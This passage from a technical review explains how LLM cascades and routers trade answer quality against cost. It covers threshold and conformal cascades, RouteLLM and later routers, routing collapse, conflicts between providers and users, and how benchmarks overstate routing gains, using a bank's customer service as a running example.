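where $\hat q_i$ and $\hat c_i$ are the estimated quality and cost of model $i$, and $\lambda$ is the price of cost in units of quality. It then runs the cheapest model in the set that has not yet run, and updates the estimates.

Suppose a small model has an estimated quality of 0.5 and costs 0.5, while a large one has an estimated quality of 0.8 and costs 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the small model alone is worth 0.45, the large one 0.70, and both together 0.65 if we ignore uncertainty. Cascade routing therefore runs the large model first. If the estimated quality of the large model's answer then falls to 0.1, stopping is worth 0 and adding the small model is worth 0.35, so cascade routing runs the small model next. An ordinary cascade can't skip the small model or run it after the large one.

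Dekoninck and colleagues proved that this strategy is optimal for a given budget, assuming the estimates are right. The strategy stays within that budget only on average over many requests.

In the experiments, the advantage of cascade routing depended heavily on how well answer quality could be estimated. On SWE-Bench, where models fix bugs in real software, cascade routing with ten models scored 54.2, against 38.5 for a threshold cascade and 40.5 for routing alone. The score averages quality over a range of budgets. However, the method judged each fix with the benchmark's hidden tests, which a programmer with a new bug would not have. On general question sets, where answers could not be judged reliably, its lead over the best older method was about half a point in three of four comparisons and 1.3 points in the fourth.

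Longer cascades also have more settings to fit, which can mislead an operator. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) compared cascades of different lengths on the data used to choose their thresholds and on new questions. The larger family of three-stage cascades always did at least as well as shorter ones on the threshold data, but not necessarily on the new questions.

### Training the decision directly

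Huang and colleagues argue that better quality estimates do not always lead to better decisions. Suppose calling another model is truly worth 0.10 and stopping is worth 0. One estimator predicts −0.10 for calling and 0 for stopping, and another predicts 0.25 and 0.15. The first has the smaller total squared error, 0.040 against 0.045, but it wrongly ranks stopping above calling, while the second ranks them correctly.

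Their system therefore learns the decisions directly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that lead to high rewards. At each step it can stop or call any model it has not yet used. The reward is the change in a weighted sum of answer quality and money saved, so an extra call is rewarded only if it improves the answer enough to outweigh its cost. Huang and colleagues reported that the system outperformed strong baselines and could use new models without retraining. It needs no quality estimator in operation, but training still requires scored answers from the candidate models, so the bank would have to grade past replies with either approach.

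### Costs on the operator's own machines

Prices per token are of little use to an operator that runs models on its own hardware. In *Cluster, Route, Escalate*, Moslem, Kacmajor and colleagues (2026) measured how long each model took on their own graphics processors with up to 32 requests running at once. Their system groups similar questions, assigns each group to a model, and uses a small trained scorer to escalate doubtful answers from the cheaper models. These are some of their results on 201 telecommunications mathematics problems.

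| System | Correct | Time per output token | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 67.3% | 29.0 ms | 214 s |
| Routing and escalation, looser budget | 67.4% | 21.5 ms | 194 s |
| Gemma 4 26B without reasoning | 66.3% | 26.3 ms | 36 s |

The combined system is the cheapest of the three per token, but it takes more than five times as long per request as Gemma, which writes short answers. Gemma alone would be the better choice for a bank with customers waiting. Moslem and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after rebuilding FrugalGPT for the same models. With a time budget of 35 seconds per request, it sent every question to Gemma instead of working as a cascade.

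They also tested whether the scorer chose the right answers to escalate. Accuracy was 6.1 points higher on competition mathematics and 3.0 points higher on telecommunications knowledge than when the same number of answers were escalated at random. The 1.7-point gain on telecommunications mathematics was not statistically significant. On competition mathematics, escalating the longest answers worked as well as using the scorer. Length distorts a confidence score, but a very long answer can be a sign that the problem is too hard for a small model.

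Using two processors per model instead of one also changed which questions went to which model on all three benchmarks, even with the same budget.

### Thresholds with an error bound

An operator who wants a threshold that keeps wrong answers below, say, 5% usually starts with *calibration*, which adjusts the scores so that, for example, 90% of answers scored 0.9 are correct. Kotte's calibration reduced the average gap between score and accuracy from 0.12 to 0.03. But *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) points out that calibration alone does not make a score useful. If a model gives every answer a score of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but the cascade cannot use them to choose which answers to escalate.

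In *Conformal Cascade*, Dou, Lian and Li (2026) derived a bound that holds for a finite number of labelled questions and does not require calibrated confidence. The method can be used for multiple-choice questions.

1. The model answers each labelled question 16 times. The score of an option is 1 minus the share of samples that chose it, so popular options have low scores.
2. The operator chooses an error level $\alpha$ and sorts the scores of the correct options. With 199 questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 180th lowest score.
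3. On a new question, the cascade keeps every option whose score is at or below the threshold. If exactly one remains, it returns that option. Otherwise it escalates.

If the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so that option has at least a 90% chance of passing. If the 16 samples split 10, 4, 1 and 1, the options score 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94. Only the first option passes at a threshold of 0.5, so the cascade accepts it, whereas the first two pass at 0.8 and the cascade escalates.

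Each model can add its own errors, so with $K$ models

$$\Pr[\text{wrong answer and accepted}] \le K\alpha.$$

To meet a 5% limit with two models, the operator would set $\alpha$ to 2.5%. In tests with Llama models and $\alpha = 10\%$, the final set omitted the correct option in 13.0% of cases on one medical benchmark, above 10% but within the 20% bound.

The bound holds on average over all questions, so one group of customers could get far more wrong answers than another. It also stops applying if the questions change. If even the last model leaves several options, the cascade returns the most frequent one without any guarantee. The method needs a finite list of possible answers, so it does not yet cover the bank's free-text replies.

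An error bound does not guarantee a saving either. Dou and colleagues priced the large model at 2.7 times the small one, so the small model had to answer more than 37% of questions on its own for the cascade to save money. At $\alpha = 10\%$, the small Llama model did so for 96% of questions on a reading test, 31% on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and none on two harder benchmarks. On MMLU, the cascade cost 2.86 times as much as the small model, compared with 2.70 times for the large model alone, and was 0.3 points more accurate than the large model.

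This comparison also lets the large model answer 16 times, whereas an operator would normally call it once. Unless the operator gets a discount for repeated samples, it has to pay for 16 small calls to avoid one large call. At a price ratio of 2.7, the small calls cost more than the large one. At the ratio of 80 between Claude Fable and Haiku, the cascade could save money if fewer than 80% of requests escalated.

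Other recent methods certify thresholds for large document collections. *Task Cascades* starts with very cautious thresholds and adjusts them, using a statistical test to confirm that the cascade still meets the target accuracy. *CascadeFilter* (2026) uses a reference model to label a random sample from a fixed collection. Two stages of small models then handle the documents they can, and the reference model handles the rest. These guarantees suit a bank sorting a million archived letters better than one answering new questions every day, because the archive stays the same after the test.

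### Speculative decoding

*Speculative decoding* also combines a small model with a large one, but it preserves the large model's output distribution. In the version Leviathan and colleagues described in 2023, the small model drafts a few tokens, and the large model computes its own probabilities for all of them in a single pass. The procedure accepts a drafted token $t$ with probability $\min(1, p(t)/q(t))$, where $q(t)$ is the small model's probability for $t$ and $p(t)$ is the large model's. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0, p(t)-q(t))$.

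The chance that the output contains token $t$ at this position is then

$$\min(p(t), q(t)) + \max(0,\, p(t)-q(t)) = p(t).$$

The first term covers accepted drafts and the second covers replacements. Suppose the small model gives "refund" a probability of 0.8 and "credit" 0.2, while the large model gives each word 0.5. The procedure accepts a drafted "refund" with probability 0.5/0.8, so "refund" appears half the time. The rejected drafts all become "credit", which raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.5.

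The large model still processes every request, so the main gain is speed. It can check several tokens in about the time it takes to write one. The procedure needs the token probabilities of both models, so it is usually used by the company running the models, not by a customer such as the bank.

With speculative decoding, the bank's customers would get replies with the same distribution as the large model's, including the same rates of errors and refusals. A cascade doesn't guarantee this, because when it accepts a draft, the customer receives the small model's answer and the large model never processes the question.

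## Routers and what they are trained to optimise

Unlike a cascade, a router has no answer to inspect, so it has to predict how well each model would answer. Varangot-Reille and colleagues give the usual objective: for a request $q$, choose the model $M$ with the highest value of

$$s(q, M) - \lambda\, C_M(q),$$

among the models whose cost $C_M(q)$ fits the budget. Here $s(q,M)$ is the quality of the answer, and the price weight $\lambda$ is the amount of quality the operator would give up to save one dollar. The cost can also be waiting time or energy. An operator can estimate the cost well from a price list and a guess at the length of the reply. Quality has no price list, and somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer before training can start.

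### One decision with numbers

Suppose the bank's router predicts that Haiku would answer the question about the hotel's double charge correctly with probability 0.80, Sonnet with 0.90 and Fable with 0.94. With the prices per request from the earlier cost table ($0.00045, $0.009 and $0.036), the objective gives these values.

| Price weight $\lambda$ | Haiku | Sonnet | Fable | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
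| 1 | 0.800 | 0.891 | 0.904 | Fable |
| 5 | 0.798 | 0.855 | 0.760 | Sonnet |
| 20 | 0.791 | 0.720 | 0.220 | Haiku |

The inverse of $\lambda$ is what the bank would pay for one more right answer. Moving from Haiku to Sonnet costs about 8.6 cents per additional right answer, and moving from Sonnet to Fable costs about 67 cents. The router therefore picks Haiku if an additional right answer is worth less than 8.6 cents to the bank, Sonnet if it is worth between 8.6 and 67 cents, and Fable if it is worth more.

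If $\lambda$ stays at 5 but the predictions come from a grader biased against Sonnet's style, which rates Sonnet 0.83 instead of 0.90, Sonnet's value falls to 0.785 and the request goes to Haiku. The customer gets a worse answer because of this bias, even though the bank has changed no setting.

### Where the quality labels come from

The simplest label records whether a model's answer to a test question matches the answer key. This works only for questions with short, checkable answers, which few bank customers ask. The labels are also noisy, because a model that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. In the routing data behind *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026), 79% of the questions came from multiple-choice benchmarks, and 95% had a right-or-wrong result from a single run of each model.

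Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, measured how misleading a single run can be. They took 200 questions from each of three benchmarks, had GPT-4o reword each question in five ways, and ran six models five times on every wording. The best model for a question changed between samples in 97% of cases on graduate-level science questions and 64.5% on mathematics problems. Some of these changes are probably swaps between models of similar quality. But on a reading test, the label from a single run disagreed with the label from all 25 runs 47% of the time. They propose averaging repeated runs and subtracting a penalty for variability, which generally improved the routers they trained, but the operator must pay for many more answers per training question.

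Another model can grade answers that have no key. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, checked such a judge against answer keys, using four sizes of Google's Gemma 4. On MMLU, the gain from the smallest model to the largest was 15.9 percentage points by the judge's grades and 28.9 by the answer key. On a medical exam, the judge overstated the gain, at 50.7 points compared with 40.4 by the key. It gave full marks to confident medical prose that ended in the wrong option. On MMLU, it marked down many answers with the right option, partly because a length limit had cut off 65% of the replies. A router trained on these grades would tend to use the large model too little for general knowledge and too much for medicine. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, a judge re-labelled cases that both tested models had got wrong, and switching its instruction from strict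 to lenient changed 28% of the labels.

People can vote on free text and matters of taste, but they often lack the expertise to notice a factual error. A vote also records which answer won but not by how much. Moslem and Kelleher describe Meta-Router, which uses a few more reliable labels to correct the bias in many votes.

Finally, a company can train a router on its customers' behaviour. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI continuously trained ChatGPT's router on when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. These signals come from real requests, but they are ambiguous. A user may switch because an answer was wrong, slow or unfriendly, and a user who believes a wrong answer does not switch. The logs also contain only the answer from the model that ran. If the hard questions all went to the large model, its record can look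 worse than the small model's. Moslem and Kelleher describe a method by Tsiourvas and colleagues that corrects for this selection.

### RouteLLM step by step

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) presents the standard example of a router trained on votes. The router chooses between a strong model and a weak one, which in the main tests were GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, priced at about $24.70 and $0.24 per million tokens.

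The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors submit a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and pick a winner or declare a tie. After removing very short prompts, Ong and colleagues had 65,000 comparisons between 64 models, which left far too few for any particular pair. They therefore sorted the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score, treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak, and pooled the votes from comparisons between strong and weak models. They kept each prompt and the winner but discarded the answers, because a router's input doesn't include them.

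From these data the router learns to predict $P(\text{strong wins} \mid q)$, the probability that the strong model would win the vote on request $q$. It then applies a threshold $\alpha$:

$$\text{use the strong model if } P(\text{strong wins} \mid q) \ge \alpha.$$

If the predicted probability for the hotel question is 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 sends it to GPT-4 and a threshold of 0.7 sends it to Mixtral. Training does not use price. The operator trades quality against cost afterwards by adjusting the threshold $\alpha$, which serves the same purpose as $\lambda$.

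Ong and colleagues tried four ways of predicting the winner. The table gives the share of requests that each router had to send to GPT-4 to close half the quality gap between the two models on MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions. A router that chose at random had to send 49%.

| Router | How it predicts the winner | Trained on votes | Votes plus GPT-4's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | Re-estimates the strength of both tiers for each request, with votes on similar prompts counting up to about ten times as much | 37.9% | 23.2% |
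| Matrix factorisation | Learns a list of numbers for each model and combines it with the request's to get a score | 25.3% | 13.4% |
| BERT classifier | Adapts BERT, a small network for classifying text | 78.1% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Adapts a language model to output the winner as its next token | 28.8% | 31.5% |

In matrix factorisation, the difference between the two models' scores determines the probability:

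$$P(\text{strong wins} \mid q) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\delta_{\text{strong}}(q) - \delta_{\text{weak}}(q))}}.$$

Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 0.85 for the strong model gives 0.70.

The last column shows results after adding to the training data about 120,000 comparisons between GPT-4 and Mixtral that GPT-4 itself judged, at a cost of around $700. Most routers improved a great deal, but a language model also grades MT Bench, so some of the improvement may reflect such graders' preferences.

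The choice of labels mattered even more outside open-ended chat. On MMLU, all four routers trained only on votes did about as well as chance, and on school mathematics such routers did slightly worse than chance. Adding roughly 1,500 MMLU questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data, reduced the share of MMLU questions that the best routers had to send to GPT-4 from about half to 35%. Ong and colleagues attribute the failures to the difference between the exam questions and the prompts people type into Chatbot Arena. A bank's requests differ from both, so it would need its own labels.

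The same routers also worked, without retraining, when Ong and colleagues replaced the two models with a pair from Anthropic or a pair from Meta. The routers had apparently learned which requests are hard for weaker models in general. This helps in choosing between cost tiers, but not in working out which model is better at law or at chemistry.

### Later router designs

Later routers can represent more than a request's difficulty. Moslem and Kelleher's survey describes UniRoute, which groups example requests by similarity and measures each model's error rate in every group. It matches a new request to the nearest group, then picks the model with the lowest sum of error rate in that group and weighted cost. Adding a model requires only a test run on the labelled examples. A pool of specialists needs records like these error rates by group, although a group may mix easy and hard requests on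 the same topic.

IRT-Router borrows from *item response theory*, which testing agencies use to compare pupils who sat different exams. In the theory's common two-parameter form, a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

where $a$ measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak models. Take $a = 1$, a small model with ability 0 and a large one with ability 2. On an easy question with $b = -2$ their chances are 0.88 and 0.98, and on a hard one with $b = 1$ they are 0.27 and 0.73. The large model is worth much more on the hard question. With a single ability score per model, the stronger model also has the better chance on every question, so representing a specialist takes several scores.

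*Bandit* methods keep learning while the service runs. They usually pick the model that looks best but sometimes try another to check whether it has become better, so some customers get a worse answer. MixLLM learns from users' positive or negative feedback. Bae and colleagues use a weaker signal, treating a user who resubmits a question as dissatisfied.

Reinforcement learning allows a router to make several calls per request. The router in *Router-R1* (2025) is a small language model that alternates between reasoning and consulting other models, up to four times. It made more calls on questions that require combining several facts. After its first call, it works partly like a cascade.

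### Routing collapse

As the budget grows, trained routers increasingly send requests to the most expensive model, even when cheaper ones would do. *When Routing Collapses* (2026) reported this pattern and called it *routing collapse*. The revised version, *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026), uses the narrower name "strong-model over-selection under loose budgets" and traces the problem to ties between models.

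These routers predict a quality score for each model and choose the highest-scoring model that the budget allows. Suppose a customer asks for the bank's opening hours, and Haiku, Sonnet and Fable would all answer correctly 99% of the time. If the router predicts 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, it chooses Fable whenever the budget allows, at 80 times Haiku's price and with no gain in accuracy. If the prediction errors were random, the router would choose each model for some of these requests. Lai, Chen and Ye found that large overpayments can arise when a router also consistently favours expensive models across requests. This preference doesn't show when the budget is too low for those models.

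A router can be judged by how much it must spend to match the quality of the strongest single model, as a share of the cost of using that model for everything. On RouterBench, a standard collection of test questions with recorded answers from many models, five of seven existing routers did not match that quality at any budget. The other two matched it but saved almost nothing, needing 97.5% and 99.5% of the cost.

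EquiRouter is trained by comparing pairs of models on the same request. If one model is clearly better, training pushes its score above the other's. If the two are about equally good, training favours the cheaper one. EquiRouter matched the strongest model's quality at 89% of its cost on RouterBench, and at between 78% and 95% of its cost on three other benchmarks. Existing routers trained with an added cost penalty fell short of that quality on all four benchmarks.

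The tie rule contributed little. Removing it raised EquiRouter's cost on RouterBench only from 89.1% to 89.3%, and by at most 1.5 percentage points on the other benchmarks. Replacing the whole pairwise method with ordinary quality prediction worsened results far more, and the router then failed to match the strongest model on three of the four benchmarks. Comparing models directly on each request therefore seems to matter more than explicitly preferring the cheaper one.

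Routers can also collapse to the cheapest model. Garg and Sagtani labelled each training request with the smallest Gemma model that got full marks from the judge. For 79% of requests, this was the smallest model in the set. A router that always picks that model is therefore right 79% of the time, whatever the request, and their standard routers learned to do this. The result was the same when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced the routers' inputs with random numbers. Garg and Sagtani estimate that the collapse lowered quality on knowledge questions by 13 to 17 percentage points, and they recommend penalising more damaging mistakes more heavily in training.

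*Breaking the Tie* (2026) attributes collapse to noisy labels for individual requests and averages the labels over groups of similar requests. This fits the other findings, since noise makes it harder for a router to learn more than which model usually wins. A collapsed router then favours the largest model if its labels record only quality, or the smallest if they name the cheapest adequate model.

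### When the provider and the user want different models

The operator chooses $\lambda$, but users may prefer a different value. The provider pays for the computation, while for a user on a fixed subscription the only downside of more computation is a longer wait. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) analyses this conflict as a game. The provider has a standard model and a slower, more expensive and more accurate reasoning model. It chooses which model tries a task first and how likely a failed task is to move from the standard model to the reasoning one. The user sees this policy and decides whether to try again after a failure or give up.

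Let $p_i$ be the chance that model $i$ solves the task in one attempt, $c_i$ the provider's cost per attempt and $t_i$ the user's delay. A solved task is worth $V$ to the user, in the same units as the delay. If the user gives up, the provider loses $P$ on average, because some disappointed users cancel their subscriptions. The user maximises

$$V \cdot \Pr[\text{solved}] - \text{expected total delay},$$

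and the provider minimises

$$\text{expected computing cost} + P \cdot \Pr[\text{user gives up}].$$

A user who faces a single model keeps trying if the expected value of an attempt, $Vp_i$, exceeds the wait, $t_i$, and otherwise leaves after the first failure. If $Vp_i > t_i$ for both models, the user stays until the task is solved, which takes $1/p_i$ attempts on average. On average, the provider then pays $c_i/p_i$ and the user waits $t_i/p_i$. In this case, Mahmood's condition for agreement reduces to requiring that the model that costs less per solved task also takes less time per solved task.

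Suppose the standard model solves half of all tasks, at 1 cent and 1 minute per attempt, while the reasoning model solves 90%, at 3 cents and 1.5 minutes. On average, each solved task costs the provider 2 cents and takes the user 2 minutes with the standard model, compared with 3.3 cents and 1.7 minutes with the reasoning model. The provider therefore picks the standard model, although the user would prefer the reasoning model. If the reasoning model cost 1.5 cents per attempt, it would also be cheaper per solved task, and both would prefer it.

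With less patient users, the outcome depends on $P$. If a solved task is worth only 1.5 minutes of waiting, neither model is worth a second attempt. The provider then uses the reasoning model only if

$$P > \frac{c_2 - c_1}{p_2 - p_1} = \frac{3 - 1}{0.9 - 0.5} = 5 \text{ cents}.$$

This user also prefers the reasoning model, so the two agree only if losing the user would cost the provider more than 5 cents.

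If a solved task is worth 1.8 minutes to the user, only the reasoning model is worth waiting for. If $P$ exceeds 2.8 cents, the provider does best to start with the standard model and escalate failures with 43% probability, which is just enough to stop the user from leaving. If $P$ is lower, the provider never escalates and lets the user leave. Mahmood proves that in mixed cases like this one, the interests of the provider and the user coincide only if the provider starts with the model that is worth the user's time and never escalates.

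The provider can even gain by slowing its models down. If $P$ is smaller than the lowest cost per solved task (2 cents in the example), the provider spends less if users give up after one failure than if they keep trying. Mahmood suggests that users could protect themselves by cancelling, or that providers could let them choose a model. Users object to losing that choice. Fortune (2025) reported that many blamed the new router for the troubled launch of GPT-5.

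Mahmood also finds that escalation is rarely the provider's best policy in a model where the user reads every failed answer and has to ask again. This does not count against the cascades described earlier, because they check a draft before showing it to the user. The analysis also assumes that users know the routing policy and that each attempt has the same chance of success. In practice, providers keep their policies hidden, and a follow-up prompt can make success more likely.

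### What the objectives leave out

*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores routers on accuracy, cost, how close they come to the cheapest correct choice, whether they make the same choice when a request is reworded, and the delay they add. It does not score them on refusals or harmful answers. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin) also objects that router evaluations neglect safety, privacy, and backdoors that could be planted through the preference data.

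The usual labels are a poor measure of whether a model was right to refuse. An answer key counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Votes depend partly on how the refusal is worded, since people generally prefer one that gives a reason and offers alternatives over a bare denial, according to the user studies cited in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). For example, a bank's customer might ask how thieves copy cards, and the small model refuses while the large one explains. If the customer votes for the explanation, the router learns to send similar questions to the large model, which is what the bank wants. But the same vote from someone who wanted to copy cards would train the router in the same way. Some operators therefore handle safety outside the training objective. The open-source vLLM Semantic Router, for example, checks each request for personal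 data and for *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, before it picks a model, as *False Floors* (2026) notes.

The objective also has no term for the model that answered the previous message. A customer who has discussed a disputed payment with Sonnet might ask "And if it was in euros?" The follow-up looks easy, so a router that scores it on its own may send it to Haiku, which could contradict Sonnet's advice or refuse to continue. Lu and colleagues' rewording test does not detect this problem, because it compares versions of one request rather than successive messages in a conversation.

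Averages also hide rare but severe errors. Suppose one in 10,000 of Haiku's answers tells a customer that a fraudulent payment is genuine, and the customer loses $5,000. The expected loss is 50 cents per request, about 14 times the price of a call to Fable. Yet the error lowers Haiku's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and a training set of 1,500 labelled requests has an 86% chance of containing no example of it. Even if one appeared, a right-or-wrong label would give it the same weight as a mistake about opening hours. To train the router to avoid such errors, the bank would have to assign them a dollar cost in the labels and deliberately collect examples of them.

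## How much routing gains when it is measured

A router's accuracy means little without a comparison. Researchers usually compare it with random choice, with the *best single model* (the one that does best on average), and with an *oracle*, an imaginary router that always picks the best model for each request. Suppose the bank tries three models on five questions and writes 1 for each right answer.

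| Question | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the branch open? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Why did the hotel charge me in euros? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| How do I dispute two linked payments? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Which fee applies to my old account? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Will the hotel refund me by Friday? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share right | 40% | 40% | 60% |

Choosing a model at random gives the right answer 47% of the time on average, since 7 of the 15 answers are right. The large model is the best single model and is right 60% of the time. The oracle is right whenever at least one model is, which is 80% of the time.

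A router can save money without gaining accuracy. If calls to the small, middle and large models cost 1, 3 and 10 cents, sending all five questions to the large model costs 50 cents and gets 60% right. A router that sends the opening-hours question to the small model, the euro-charge question to the middle one and the other three to the large one also gets 60% right, but costs 34 cents. The oracle costs 16 cents if it uses the small model for the question that no model can answer.

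### Many methods, similar results

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied these yardsticks to about 390,000 recorded answers from 33 models. The answers covered 23,945 prompts from 21 datasets, including mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. One part of the benchmark has 20 small models of similar size, so a router can gain only by using their different strengths. The other has 13 flagship models with very different prices.

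With the small models, four of the five routing methods performed almost equally well. One of the four mainly groups similar prompts and needs no neural-network training. All four came close to a rule that uses the best model for each dataset. The routers had apparently learned to tell mathematics from code but had learned little about individual questions.

GPT-5 was the best single flagship model. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or matched its accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. Several other routers did not match it at any setting. OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% below GPT-5, but that result partly reflects the router's own pool of models, which users could not change.

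*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in a larger comparison of 21 methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average, and even the best configurations scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. One of the leading methods simply finds the most similar training requests and picks the model that did best on them. Pairs of strong routers sometimes chose different models for as many as 70% of requests but reached nearly the same accuracy, because each router outperformed the other on about the same number of those requests.

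Most of the shortfall comes from requests that few models can answer. In Li and colleagues' test, at most three of the 20 small models were right on 12% of prompts. Two leading routers picked a right model for only about a quarter of these prompts, which beats the 15% at most expected from random choice but is far below the oracle. Lu and colleagues found that routers kept choosing the models with the best overall record on such requests, although the models that were right varied much more than the routers' choices.

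### What happens on a new kind of task

These results come from routers tested on the kinds of request they were trained on. In *Agent-as-a-Router*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) also tested routers on unfamiliar work. Their benchmark, CodeRouterBench, has eight models and nine categories of short coding task, such as fixing a bug in one function. The researchers used 7,080 of these tasks to build the routers and 2,919 to test them. They then gave the routers *agentic* tasks, in which a model works through a whole software project over many steps.

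| Router | Short tasks | Agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| ACRouter, the team's own | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Best model for each category | 47.5% | – |
| Logistic regression | 47.3% | 19.6% |
| RouteLLM with BERT | 47.2% | 21.4% |
| Small neural network | 47.0% | 13.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B | 46.4% | 55.4% |
| RouteLLM with matrix factorisation | 46.2% | 8.9% |
| Always Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.8% | 57.1% |
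| Random choice | 38.8% | 31.3% |

Every trained router beat Opus on short tasks, where the models had real specialties. For example, Qwen3-Max scored 79% on writing tests for code, and Opus scored 39%. On agentic tasks, four of the trained routers did far worse than choosing a model at random. The matrix-factorisation router solved 8.93% of them for $9.50. Qwen3-Max alone solved the same share for $9.58, so the router probably sent nearly everything to that model, which had been a good and fairly cheap choice for short tasks.

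Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse to routers that cannot learn after training. ACRouter runs the code the chosen model writes, records how well it worked, and consults the ten most similar past tasks before choosing again. But the fine-tuned Qwen router also did not learn during the test, and it came within two points of Opus, though with the lowest success per dollar of any router in the agentic test.

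Another experiment supports the view that routers lack information. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the router with only descriptions of the models, it scored 41.4% on short tasks. Telling it each task's category did not help, but giving it a table of each model's past scores by category raised its score to 47.7%, about the same as mechanically picking the best model for each category. Opus 4.6 was the best coder on average but the worst of the eight models at routing, so being good at a task evidently does not enable a model to judge which other models would be good at it.

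### Choosing the baseline in hindsight

Researchers often choose the best single model from the same test results they use to judge the router, which inflates the score the router has to beat. Suppose ten models each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, and their errors are independent. On a test of 100 questions, the highest of the ten scores will average about 77% by luck. A router with a true accuracy of 73% would be better than any of the models but would still usually lose the comparison. On new questions, the winning model's expected accuracy would be 70%.

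For a fair comparison, the single model should be chosen on earlier data and scored on new data, as the router has to be. Luck matters less in large tests. With 10,000 questions, the best of the same ten models would score about 70.7%. Li and colleagues chose their best single model in hindsight, which helps that model, but they also reported each router at its most accurate setting, which favours the routers.

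Knowing in hindsight which model was best matters more when the type of work changes. On CodeRouterBench's data for building routers, Opus 4.6 scored highest at 42.9%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 41.2%. An operator with only those results would have chosen Opus and solved 57.1% of the agentic tasks. But in a later run reported in an appendix, GPT-5.4 alone solved 75.0%. ACRouter solved 62.5%, about 5 points more than the model an operator would have chosen and 12.5 points less than the one that turned out best.

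That last comparison needs some caution because the two runs may cover different tasks. The paper reports 176 agentic tasks, and GPT-5.4's score is 132 of 176. The other scores fit a total of 112 instead. Opus's 57.14%, for example, is 64 of 112, and no whole number of tasks out of 176 gives that percentage. If the total was 112, ACRouter's lead over Opus is only six tasks.

### Is the gap to the oracle real?

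The distance between the best single model and the oracle is the most that any router could gain. In 2026 several researchers asked how much of it actually exists. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, starts from requests that every model gets wrong, like the question about Friday's refund. If $\beta$ is their share, the oracle's accuracy is $1-\beta$, and its gain over the best single model is

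$$G = \Pr[\text{best single model wrong}] - \beta.$$

In the bank's table, the large model is wrong on 40% of questions and all three models are wrong on 20%, so $G$ is 20 percentage points. Chen measured the same quantities for current models.

| Test | Models | Questions | Best single | Oracle | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of easier benchmarks | 15 | 480 | 92.3% | 96.7% | 3.3% |
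| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% | 0% |

Chen proves that the error correlations between pairs of models cannot determine $\beta$ for three or more models, though engineers often use them to estimate the benefit of combining models. Suppose three models each fail two of four requests, and every pair has one failure in common. The oracle gets 75% if all three pairs share the same failure, but 100% if each pair shares a different one, because some model is then always right. On the mathematics test, a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted that all models would fail together on 2.1% of questions, but the actual rate was about 2.5 times as high.

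The perfect oracle score on graduate science is weak evidence of the models' knowledge. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is about one in three million. When Chen removed the options and asked for free-form answers, all the models failed the same 10 of 79 questions. An oracle gap measured on multiple-choice questions can therefore come partly from lucky guesses that no router could predict.

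The variation between runs described earlier can also introduce luck. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) reports that no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar requests when cost was ignored, but notes that luck of this kind may affect its data, which contain one response per model and request. Lu and colleagues tested for this by collecting ten answers and counting a model as right only if most of its answers were. The oracle's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, but it kept about 93% of its lead over the best router. Random variation therefore explains little of the gap on that benchmark, although the test does not rule out lucky guesses that a model repeats every time.

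Grading errors can distort the gap much more. In Garg and Sagtani's data, the AI judge gave full marks to at least one Gemma model on 79.5% of MMLU questions but to the largest model on only 58.3%, which suggests that a perfect router could gain 21 points. However, the largest model alone matched the answer key on 82.1% of the questions where its chosen option was readable. That is higher than the judge's 79.5% for all the models together, and it leaves room for a gain of at most 18 points on those questions.

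Garg and Sagtani conclude that published estimates of what routing can gain are substantially inflated, but their own figures are mixed evidence for this. On the medical exam, the judge found that no Gemma model could answer only 3.0% of the questions. Using the answer key, they put that share at about 16.7%, but this is the largest model's error rate. The true share could be lower, because smaller models may have answered some of those questions correctly. The share also depends on which models are in the pool. When they retested MMLU questions that every Gemma model had failed, DeepSeek-V3 solved 46.7% of them.

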